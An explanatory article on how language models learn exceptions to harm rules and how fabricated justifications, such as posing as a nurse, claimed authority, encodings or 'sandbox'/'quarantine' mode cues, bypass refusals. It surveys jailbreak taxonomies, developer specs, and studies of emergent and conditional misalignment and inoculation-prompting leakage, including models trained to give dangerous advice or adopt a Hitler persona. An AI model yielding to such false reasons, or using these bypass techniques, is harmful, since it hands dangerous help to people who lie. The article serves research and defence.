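# How AI models learn exceptions to harm rules, and how false justifications exploit them

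## Harm norms, their exceptions and why a stated reason is hard to check

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to answer most requests but withhold help that could cause harm. A harm norm is a rule a model has learned against giving such help. Harm norms have exceptions, where the model should help. For example, doctors need to know about poisons, security testers need to break into networks with the owner's permission, and a novelist may need to describe a murder plausibly. In most conversations, though, the model has only the user's word that they are a doctor or a novelist.

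Suppose three people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is toxic: a nurse, a parent who has just found an open bottle next to a toddler, and a woman who intends to hurt someone and falsely claims to be a nurse. The nurse should get a plain answer. The parent needs to hear at once that he should ring a poison line or the emergency services, and a refusal would delay him. The woman who is lying should not get the figure, but her message can match the real nurse's word for word.

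A stated reason is anything a user says about who they are or why they are asking, whether true or false. A fabricated justification is a false stated reason that makes a request look like a legitimate exception. The question about the painkiller is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Stated reasons matter most for dual-use requests, because the wording alone reveals little about which end the user has in mind. They should make no difference to a request for a soup recipe, which anyone can have without giving a reason, or for a nerve gas recipe, which no reason can justify providing.

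A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to withhold. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, and at least three include false reasons. A harmful request presented as academic research falls under impersonation and fictional scenarios. A false claim to be an administrator is privilege escalation, while appeals to expert authority or to an emergency count as persuasion. The categories come partly from earlier literature and partly from a challenge in which 48 master's students in Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. Success rates against a small academic model would not carry over to today's commercial ones, so the catalogue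 of methods is more useful here. It also covers attacks spread over several harmless-looking turns, so a false reason may come well before the request it supports.

### How models learn the rule along with its exceptions

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Harm norms appear throughout that text, in safety leaflets, professional codes and moderators' warnings, and so do their exceptions. A toxicology handbook gives doses because its readers are clinicians, and a pharmacist answers a colleague's question but would refuse a stranger's. A model that predicts such text well has learned that a speaker's role changes what other people will tell them. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that models also absorb patterns of social influence and negotiation from human dialogue, and that attackers can use those patterns against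 the models.

Developers then train the model on human judgements. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and their preferences determine the model's reward. Refusal training is the part that rewards the model for refusing requests judged harmful and complying with the rest.

Here the model learns exceptions from raters' labels. A rater might see the nurse's message and two candidate answers, one giving the toxic dose and one refusing. She cannot check whether the sender is a nurse. If she prefers the helpful answer, the model is rewarded for giving the dose to someone who merely claimed to be one. Many such comparisons can teach a model which roles justify which kinds of help, but they cannot teach it which claimants are lying, except where a lie shows in the text, because the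 rater did not know either.

Written specifications are a more recent route, and they overlap with the older ones. When OpenAI introduced the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said that the people who supply human feedback would use the document as guidelines. Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses it directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Fortune (2026) described a method in which the model critiques and revises its own answers against the written principles, which reduces reliance on human raters. The model can then learn an exception in the document from thousands of examples that no person wrote.

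Outsiders cannot easily tell how strongly any one passage shapes the finished model. Yuval Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic gives little context on how it uses the constitution to train Claude. In March 2026, OpenAI called the Model Spec a target to train toward and evaluate against, and declined to claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The written rules are therefore good evidence of what the developers want, but how the models behave has to be tested.

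### What Anthropic has written about unverified reasons

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to replace a 2023 list of principles. The constitution's stated aim is a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world.

Claude typically cannot confirm who it is talking to, so Anthropic asks it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer. Others are safe enough to answer even if most senders mean harm, because little is at stake. A stated reason can shift the judgement in either direction. In Anthropic's example, Claude may give more latitude on maximum medication doses where it has good evidence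 that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people pose in such roles as part of a jailbreak. The decision depends heavily on what counts as good evidence, which Anthropic mostly leaves to Claude's judgement.

The text leaves room for the benefit of the doubt too. Anthropic sees real downsides to needless refusal, and it counts assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the failures it wants Claude to avoid. It also asks Claude to scrutinize claims that would unlock behaviour more closely than claims that would make Claude more careful. This asymmetry makes sense because someone who lies to get a more cautious answer gains very little.

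For a few behaviours, Anthropic replaces weighing with hard constraints, one of which, as Fortune noted, forbids meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that bright lines make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps them for especially high-stakes cases, where Claude should hold firm even against an argument that seems compelling. A hard constraint is in effect a harm norm with no exceptions, so a stated reason can't change Claude's response, even when it is true. Anthropic accepts that an honest biodefence researcher whose request violates the constraint will get the same refusal as a terrorist.

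### What OpenAI has written about them

OpenAI relies more on rank. Its latest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimization. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four earlier updates since September 2025, including one in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

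OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline, from highest to lowest. Developers and users cannot override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, for instance on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or cause people direct physical harm. Contextual cues alone can override guidelines. OpenAI also instructed the model not to let lower-level content, including moral arguments, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same.

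This arrangement works well when a user asks the model to set a root rule aside because lives are at stake, since that argument doesn't give the user the authority to override the rule. It works less well when the user doesn't ask it to set any rule aside. In OpenAI's 2024 example, the model refuses a request for shoplifting tips but answers someone who claims to own a shop and wants to know which methods to watch for. The claim turns the request into one for help preventing theft, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Most of the fabricated justifications that matter work this way. The liar in the opening example claims to be a nurse and does not dispute that the model should keep toxic doses from poisoners.

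OpenAI knew that the shop owner might be lying. One default in the 2024 Spec was to assume best intentions, and OpenAI treated a case like this as misuse by the user, covered by its usage policies, rather than a fault in the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a shoplifter who lies still gets the answer. This is acceptable for shoplifting, but OpenAI set a stricter rule for more serious harms in its 2025 text, which says that additional context does not justify detailed, actionable guidance for causing harm.

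The October 2026 revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Months of questions about ward rotas make it more likely that a user is a nurse, but users write most of that history themselves, so a patient liar could fake it. OpenAI also noted in 2025 that a model running inside a developer's application cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. System messages are a more promising channel, since only OpenAI can send them and they can carry facts about the user, such as age, that the user cannot override. Verified access, which gives wider help only to people whose role someone has checked outside the conversation, would need a channel like this.

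The new Spec has a flat rule for one kind of unverified context, which is any suggestion that a task is a simulation. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level instruction that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task is described as a simulation or shows signs of being one. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and not direct effects.

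His main new criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious weakness for teaching exceptions, because a model cannot learn where an exception stops from an example in which every cue points the same way. Useful examples would have a plausible reason, conflicting cues and an answer that could do damage.

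### Earlier research on exceptions and on jailbreaks

Before chatbots were widely used, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested whether language models could predict when people would accept breaking a rule. They wrote short stories about three everyday rules: do not cut in line, do not interfere with other people's property, and do not jump into the pool in a way that splashes everyone. They varied the details so that people found some breaches acceptable and others not. The models of the day predicted these judgements poorly. Prompting a model to work through intermediate questions, such as what the rule is for and who gains or loses if someone breaks it, improved its predictions. This method beat the existing models by 6.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

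Their result concerns moral judgement on known facts. In the story, the person cutting in line really does have an emergency, but a chatbot gets its facts from the person making the request. A model could match human judgements about exceptions perfectly and still tell someone posing as a nurse what dose is toxic, because a real nurse should have that information.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text fluently as well as to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking an instruction that the model would otherwise follow. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining gives a model abilities across an enormous range of text, such as reading unusual encodings, while safety training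 covers a much narrower range. Giarrusso and colleagues use mismatched generalisation to explain why disguised spellings and split words can get past a model's safeguards.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks and tested them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and an early Claude. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the models' own red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) sets. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result doesn't show how well the attacks would work on current ones. The two causes remain a common explanation for jailbreaks.

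Fabricated justifications only partly fit the scheme. Some set helpfulness against safety, and a claim in an unfamiliar form may fall outside what safety training covered. But a false reason can also succeed when training has worked as intended. For example, developers may train a model to help nurses, and someone may then falsely claim to be a nurse. More safety training of the same kind would make the model stricter with everyone who makes that claim, including real nurses.

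### Two errors and how researchers measure them

A model that must act on a stated reason can err by accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Researchers usually measure the first error by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, and the second by the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that it refuses. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

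Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the judge, who may be a person or another model, and on the threshold for success. One study may count any answer that is not a refusal, while another counts only answers with usable detail. The rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker may make. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who may try ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The same model could therefore have a rate of 10% in a study that allows one attempt and 65% in a study that allows ten.

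In an ordinary test, researchers decide beforehand which requests are harmful. When a request includes a reason, the right label depends on whether the reason is true, which the text does not show. Researchers therefore have to stipulate whether it is true, and the same replies get opposite scores depending on what they choose. For example, they may assume that every user who claims to be a nurse is lying and count each answer as a successful attack, or assume that every such user is honest and count each refusal as an error.

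The chance of wrongly helping a liar is also tied to the chance of wrongly refusing a nurse. Suppose a model answers the nurse's message with the toxic dose with probability p. If a liar sends the same message in the same context, she also gets the dose with probability p, and the real nurse is refused with probability 1 − p. The chance of accepting the false claim and the chance of rejecting the true one therefore always add up to 1. Training can raise or lower p, and the best value depends on how many of the senders are lying and how much damage they could do. But training cannot reduce both errors while the model sees the same words and must either give the dose or refuse. To reduce both, a developer needs a way to tell the two women apart, such as a detail the liar gets wrong or a credential that someone has checked, or else an answer that is useful to the nurse and of little use to a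 poisoner.

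## How permission learned in training spreads to other requests

A developer who wants a model to tell nurses which doses are toxic can train it on thousands of conversations in which a nurse asks and the model answers. Many rules fit those examples and earn the same reward in training. The model could learn to give doses to nurses, to give doses to anyone who mentions a ward, to give nurses whatever they ask for, or to answer any question about doses. These rules lead to different answers only when someone sends a request that the examples did not cover.

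Training examples teach the model that a behaviour is acceptable under some condition, which the model has to infer. If it infers too broad a condition, a fabricated justification can work even if it doesn't closely resemble the real exception. Most of the experimental evidence comes from fine-tuning studies, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples and then look for changes in how it responds to other kinds of requests.

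### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In the central experiment, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks. In every example, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with security holes and no warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on requests unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment, broadly bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

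Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written in reply to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the researchers rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code and give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The purposes and phrasing varied. Neither control became broadly misaligned. The researchers argued that supplying flawed code to a teacher who asks for it requires no bad intentions, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting programmer does. On this account, a stated reason in the training data changes what a model learns from identical answers, which should help developers teach exceptions.

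Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times with different random seeds. They asked each model the eight open-ended questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, including one about how to make a quick buck. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, as in 2025. When the researchers wrapped each question in text resembling the training prompts, which referred to preparing class materials and stated that the purpose was legitimate, misaligned answers rose to 7.1% on average, and much higher on some questions. Asked about gender roles in this wrapping, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. For models trained on the secure code, the rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero with and without the wrapping, so the wrapping alone does not explain the effect.

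The GPT-4.1 models gave bad answers even though the wrapper also told them that the answer would contain no intentional errors, so they had not taken C to be a teacher who needs flawed code. But the wrapper imitated the training prompts in both layout and meaning, so the result does not show whether the models were reacting to the idea of teaching or to the format of the message. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, which was fine-tuned on the same data but gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the wrapper and 0.4% with a template that resembled a coding task.

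A contextual trigger is wording that brings out a behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces triggers because a model can fit the training examples either by shifting its behaviour everywhere or by tying the behaviour to features of the examples, such as a code template or a classroom. The reason given in the educational data suppressed the general shift but left some of the tied behaviour in place. The triggered behaviour also extends well beyond the training examples. The GPT-4.1 models learned to write flawed code for teachers, and in a classroom setting they behaved worse on subjects that had nothing to do with code.

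### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A model can learn a condition for harmful behaviour from its training data even when the data never states it. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the researchers gave the questions a maritime theme, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip.

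The effect was larger when the researchers trained the models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With no special prompt, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% misaligned answers and GPT-4.1 below 2.1%, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, so both models would have passed a safety test made up of ordinary questions. When the researchers added a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) asking for answers formatted as Python code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

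Further training on good examples came closer to removing the misalignment. The researchers took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, and in the checkpoint the researchers examined closely, these were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so a small amount of the misalignment remained. The result suggests that the number of good examples a model sees matters a great deal, and commercial developers supply far more than 10,000.

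### Inoculation prompting and its leakage

Some developers create a condition on purpose through inoculation prompting. They add text in training that asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour, so that the model shows it less when the text is absent. Suppose a developer has data that teaches something useful but also contains bad advice that is hard to filter out. The developer puts an instruction such as "give bad advice" before every example and trains as usual. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad advice, the model can fit the data with less change to its general character. In effect, the model has learned an exception. The developer then deploys it without the instruction and hopes that nobody will meet the exception's condition.

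MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning at Anthropic, and that Anthropic had begun using the method to train Claude. They measured this reduction without the inoculation text in the prompt, so the figure doesn't cover how the models behave when a prompt contains similar text.

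Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training eight GPT-4.1 models on the insecure code under a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious, then trying other system prompts. Misaligned answers returned when the prompt asked the model to be direct and honest, or truth-seeking, and especially often when it asked for political incorrectness. The highest rates were around 31%. The same prompts produced no misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

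Another test used a dataset that mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 distinctively formatted answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a question came in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Inoculation failed in one of them. Of the other nine, when tested with no system prompt, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far higher than in models trained without inoculation. An instruction to be funny when role-playing also brought the persona back, and so did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction. Results varied widely between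 training runs, and under the instruction to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler while others did so 90% of the time.

An opposite instruction can work as a trigger, which is a risk for anyone who writes exceptions. If a model has attached a permission learned from research requests to talk of research in general, "this is not for research" could switch the permission on, when a developer might expect it to switch the permission off. No one has shown this for a real research exception, but in these experiments the wording around an idea often mattered more than whether the prompt affirmed or denied it.

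The choice of condition also mattered. When the researchers inoculated against the Hitler persona with a more specific instruction, to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, the persona disappeared in every training run and came back only under prompts very close to the original. They tested only two instructions and treat the contrast as an illustration, but it fits the idea that a condition that closely describes the behaviour leaves less for the model to infer.

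Two features of commercial training also reduce the leakage. The first is training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had generated the wrong answers itself, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation text no longer triggered misalignment. The exact text triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. The benefit was also large for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B showed none. The second feature is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact text was 18.4% in the ordinary set-up, 6.3% when the training answers came from a reasoning model with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% when the reasoning was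 kept. The model may learn what the permission depends on from written reasoning such as "the user wants a wrong answer here".

With some combinations of model and data, the learned permission hardly spreads to other requests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B, using the published data and training settings, and found 3 misaligned answers among 721 valid ones, or 0.42%. Dubiński and colleagues had also reported a low rate under harmless cues for this combination. The replication was a side experiment in a study of stratified inoculation prompting, a variant meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger misaligned answers. In a matched comparison, the standard method produced 5 misaligned answers out of 742 and the variant produced 6 out of 731, far too few to tell whether the variant helps. Researchers have also tried to repair the triggers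 afterwards, for example with consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to a reframed request as it does to the plain one.

### Which prompts restore the behaviour

If an opposite instruction can act as a trigger, comparing the text of prompts is a poor way to predict which ones are dangerous. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's hidden states instead. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers called activations. Two prompts that share no words can produce similar lists, which means the model processes them similarly.

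They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of bad advice covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. Every training example carried the instruction that the assistant was malicious. The researchers then tried a broad range of system prompts and recorded two things for each. One was how often it brought back misaligned answers. The other was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to reply. They compared that state with the average state over all the training examples:

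similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos( h(q, t), μ )

Here h(q, t) is the hidden state when question q follows system prompt t, and μ is the training average. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Similarity and behaviour were measured on different questions.

The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation text restored. Across prompts, similarity of hidden states predicted this rate well, with a rank correlation (1 means two orderings agree perfectly) of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. A standard measure of how similar the texts were in meaning predicted it less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The gap was larger in a second test, where the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters. Similarity of hidden states gave correlations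 of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity between the texts gave weak negative correlations of −0.24 and −0.19.

The comparison somewhat favours the hidden states, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation and the text measure had no comparable setting to choose. The result is also a correlation in one family of small models, and the researchers did not alter the hidden states to test whether the model's behaviour changed. If the result holds more widely, the learned condition C would be a region of the model's internal states, and any wording that produced a state in that region would satisfy it. A fabricated justification could then satisfy C without being worded like the honest requests in the training data, as long as the model represented the two alike. The next section covers how stated reasons affect a model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal.

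### A condition with its own token

Ordinary words carry associations, so one possible remedy is to give the condition a word that has none. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Before the usual fine-tuning, they gave the token a meaning by training the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. The documents described AI systems that behave unsafely when the token places them in a quarantine context and normally everywhere else, with commentary attributing the difference to the context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the quarantine context, and tested it without the token.

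The method partly worked. The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same system prompts but none of the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. O'Brien and colleagues then tested the boundary by telling the model in ordinary English, without the special token, that it was in some kind of mode.

| System prompt describes the assistant as | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
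|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant, with no mode | 21% | 17% |
| In sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| In simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| In quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave 0% and 2%, so the model learned this sensitivity along with the advice. The new token had no built-in link to the English word "quarantine", yet that word raised misalignment the most. "Sandbox" and "simulation" also undid much of the protection. In versions trained by reinforcement learning, English synonyms for the token, or a sentence saying the model was not in the quarantine context, often brought the behaviour back too. The researchers put all these cues in the system prompt, which users of a consumer chatbot normally cannot write, so the table does not show what the same claim would do in a user's message.

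Training on more explanatory documents did not reliably help models limit the behaviour to the permitted context. Misalignment fell as the documents grew to 300 million tokens and then rose again. In a separate series of models, the rate of risky advice was 26% at 300 million tokens and 38% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models learn a described behaviour more readily than the restriction attached to it. This possibility matters for developers who teach exceptions through written documents, because a model could learn "give the toxic dose" more firmly than "only to clinicians". Their method also did no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and the settings that suited the 120-billion-parameter model worked poorly for smaller and larger ones.

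A special token can also make a condition hard to fake. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous dual-use answers only when a particular token opens the assistant's turn, and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model writes that token, and a user's message cannot put one in that position. Users who paste it into their own text get a refusal. This prevents users from forging the token, whereas any user can type a claim to be a nurse. The quarantine results suggest also testing whether, in any such design, talk of being authorised or of being in a special mode can unlock the answers without the token. The refusals are also approximate, because an automatic hazard score determines which training passages get the mark.

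### Training that states no condition

In all the experiments so far, the bad behaviour came with a distinguishing feature that a model could treat as its condition. When training simply rewards harmful answers on one subject, the only such feature is the subject. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) studied this case with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with requests from a single category of harm, then tested the models on the others. The average score across categories was about 4.6 on a scale where 5 is the most harmful. Models scored only slightly higher on the category they had trained on. The main exception was a model trained on privacy violations, which generalised less.

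So restricting the training requests to one subject did little to restrict the permission. The model learned something closer to a general policy of complying than to a rule that allowed harmful help with one topic. The comparison with exceptions is limited, because the reward favoured answers that broke the safety policy more severely, and no developer teaching a medical exception would use such a reward.

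Removing refusals on one topic can also reduce them on others, even when training doesn't reward harm. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes using machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing a learned behaviour, to stop models refusing in one area. Removing refusals about cybersecurity lowered a Mistral model's refusal rate on general safety questions. Removing refusals about safety lowered refusal rates on cybersecurity and bias in both the Mistral model and a Qwen model. Including examples of continued refusal in the other areas restored most of the lost refusals, though not always all of them. Removing refusals in one area is closer to what a developer does when loosening a harm norm for one profession. The results therefore support the view that training data for an exception should also contain plenty of cases where the norm still holds.

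Compliance with harmless requests does not seem to spread in the same way. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, filled the earlier turns of a conversation with examples of an assistant complying with both harmless and harmful requests, then gave the model one of 1,404 harmful requests. The model's weights did not change, so this is learning from context rather than training. The harmless and harmful examples had different effects in all four models, which means the models did not learn only that the assistant complies. Adding harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply with the harmful request, had no clear effect on OLMo-3.1-32B, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B.

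Dai and Patel also tested earlier versions of OLMo from different stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples did make the model comply with more harmful requests. The effect was gone after the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only what to do, while these pairs can show it a bad answer next to a good one. That may be why the later stage taught the model to be helpful without helping with everything, but the experiment compares whole stages of training and does not isolate the cause.

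Whether a model treats harmful text as permission depends partly on how the text is presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers in a prompt either as demonstrations of how the assistant behaves or as evidence of what a third party had written. The answers raised broad misalignment more when presented as demonstrations than as evidence, by 30.0 percentage points in finance and 31.6 in sports. This is reassuring for a model that reads harmful material, such as a moderator's case file, but less so for a conversation in which the assistant's own earlier turns contain harmful answers.

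### From deliberate misbehaviour to legitimate exceptions

Most of these studies deliberately train bad behaviour and test where else it appears. A developer who teaches a medical exception is instead training good behaviour, since clinicians have innocent reasons to ask about doses. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well the more strongly a model already associates the behaviour with bad character. Their results fit this, with the Hitler persona leaking most, insecure code less, and wrong trivia answers least once the model had written them itself. If they are right, training a model to tell nurses which doses are toxic should leak less than any of these.

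The educational code is the best counterexample, because writing flawed code for a security class is also legitimate and GPT-4.1 still gave some misaligned answers after training on it. But the researchers measured misaligned opinions and bad advice, not whether a false claim to be teaching made the models more willing to help with, say, a burglary. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The fine-tuned models also saw thousands of examples of a single kind and few or no refusals, whereas a commercial model learns its exceptions alongside many cases where it should refuse. These differences make it unsafe to apply the percentages to a deployed chatbot. The more general finding, that a model can tie a permission to incidental features of its training examples, also holds for harmless behaviour, as the capital-letters test shows.

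*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained a model on behaviour that was meant to be acceptable. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,294 persuasive arguments, each paired with one of 56 claims on topics chosen as benign, and then tested whether the model would persuade without being asked. The model began to argue for uncontroversially harmful claims, so it had apparently learned to persuade whatever the subject. However, the dataset's original compilers had deliberately included arguments that used false claims, to test how well deception works, so the model may have learned dishonesty along with persuasion.

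A direct experiment would train a legitimate exception and measure where else it applied. For example, training on nurses who ask about drug doses should make a model more likely to answer them. Researchers would then compare its responses to other requests before and after training. If the model also became more likely to answer novelists who ask about doses, the exception would have spread to other reasons. If it became more likely to answer nurses who ask about malware, the exception would have spread to other subjects. If it became more likely to answer questions about doses when the user gave no reason, it would have dropped the condition altogether. The tests would also need to include rewordings and denials of the reason, because those often acted as triggers after inoculation.

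The controls could follow the insecure-code study. One group of models would learn from the same answers without any reason attached, and another from the same nurses asking harmless questions. A third would learn from the exception together with refusals of people whose reasons do not fit their requests. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) offers a pattern for the third group. It trains a model on users with the right credentials for the task, the wrong ones, or none, so that the model learns both when to grant access and when to refuse it. It studies access to restricted data and uses permission labels as credentials, so it does not show how a model treats a nurse's unsupported claim. The experiment would also need several training runs, and many answers per question because 800 answers would contain only about three failures at a leakage rate of 0.4%.

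Nobody appears to have published this experiment with a medical, research or self-defence exception. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to refuse fewer dual-use security requests and available only to approved users. On an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, it completed 95.0%. The ordinary model completed 1.5%, or 2.0% when approved users ran it without the extra filters. OpenAI is well placed to run a version of the experiment, because it has trained a very large exception into a commercial model and can compare that model with the unmodified one. The announcement gives completion rates only for security requests, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to help with poisons or fraud. OpenAI trained the model's successor, announced in *GPT‑6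 Cyber* (November 2026), to stay within the scope that researchers set. This addresses a different kind of spread, from systems the user may test to systems the user may not.

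## How a reason changes the model's judgement of harm

A chatbot could tell the woman who falsely claims to be a nurse the toxic dose for two different reasons, though its reply would be the same. Her claim might lead the model to represent the question as routine clinical work, which would mean it had accepted weak evidence, as a human pharmacist might. Or the model might still represent the question as dangerous but answer anyway, because the claim weakened its tendency to refuse. The fault would then be that the danger it registered had too little effect on its answer.

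The two faults also need different remedies. A monitor that reads a model's internal signal of harm could catch the second but would miss the first. A developer who wants to help real nurses should want their claims to lower the signal somewhat, because a nurse's question about doses is less dangerous than a stranger's. Researchers examine the activations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to find out which change a reason causes.

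### Finding and using a direction

Because a hidden state is a list of numbers, researchers can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Suppose researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden state h at the same layer and token position each time. They then average each set and subtract:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

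The result r is a direction that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as topic and length, and keeps what differs between the sets. The method assumes that models encode high-level concepts as directions in this space, an assumption that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis.

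Projection measures how far a new hidden state lies along the direction:

projection(h) = ⟨h, r⟩ / ‖r‖

Here ⟨h, r⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. Steering changes the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

In a toy model with only two activations, if harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), then r is (2, 0). A new request with the state (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Steering with α = −1 moves the state to (0.5, 4), which lowers the projection to 0.5 and leaves the second activation unchanged.

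A projection shows that a signal is present, and steering tests whether changing that signal changes the model's behaviour. Neither method establishes what the signal represents, because r includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* notes that researchers have little theory for choosing the size of α.

### The refusal direction

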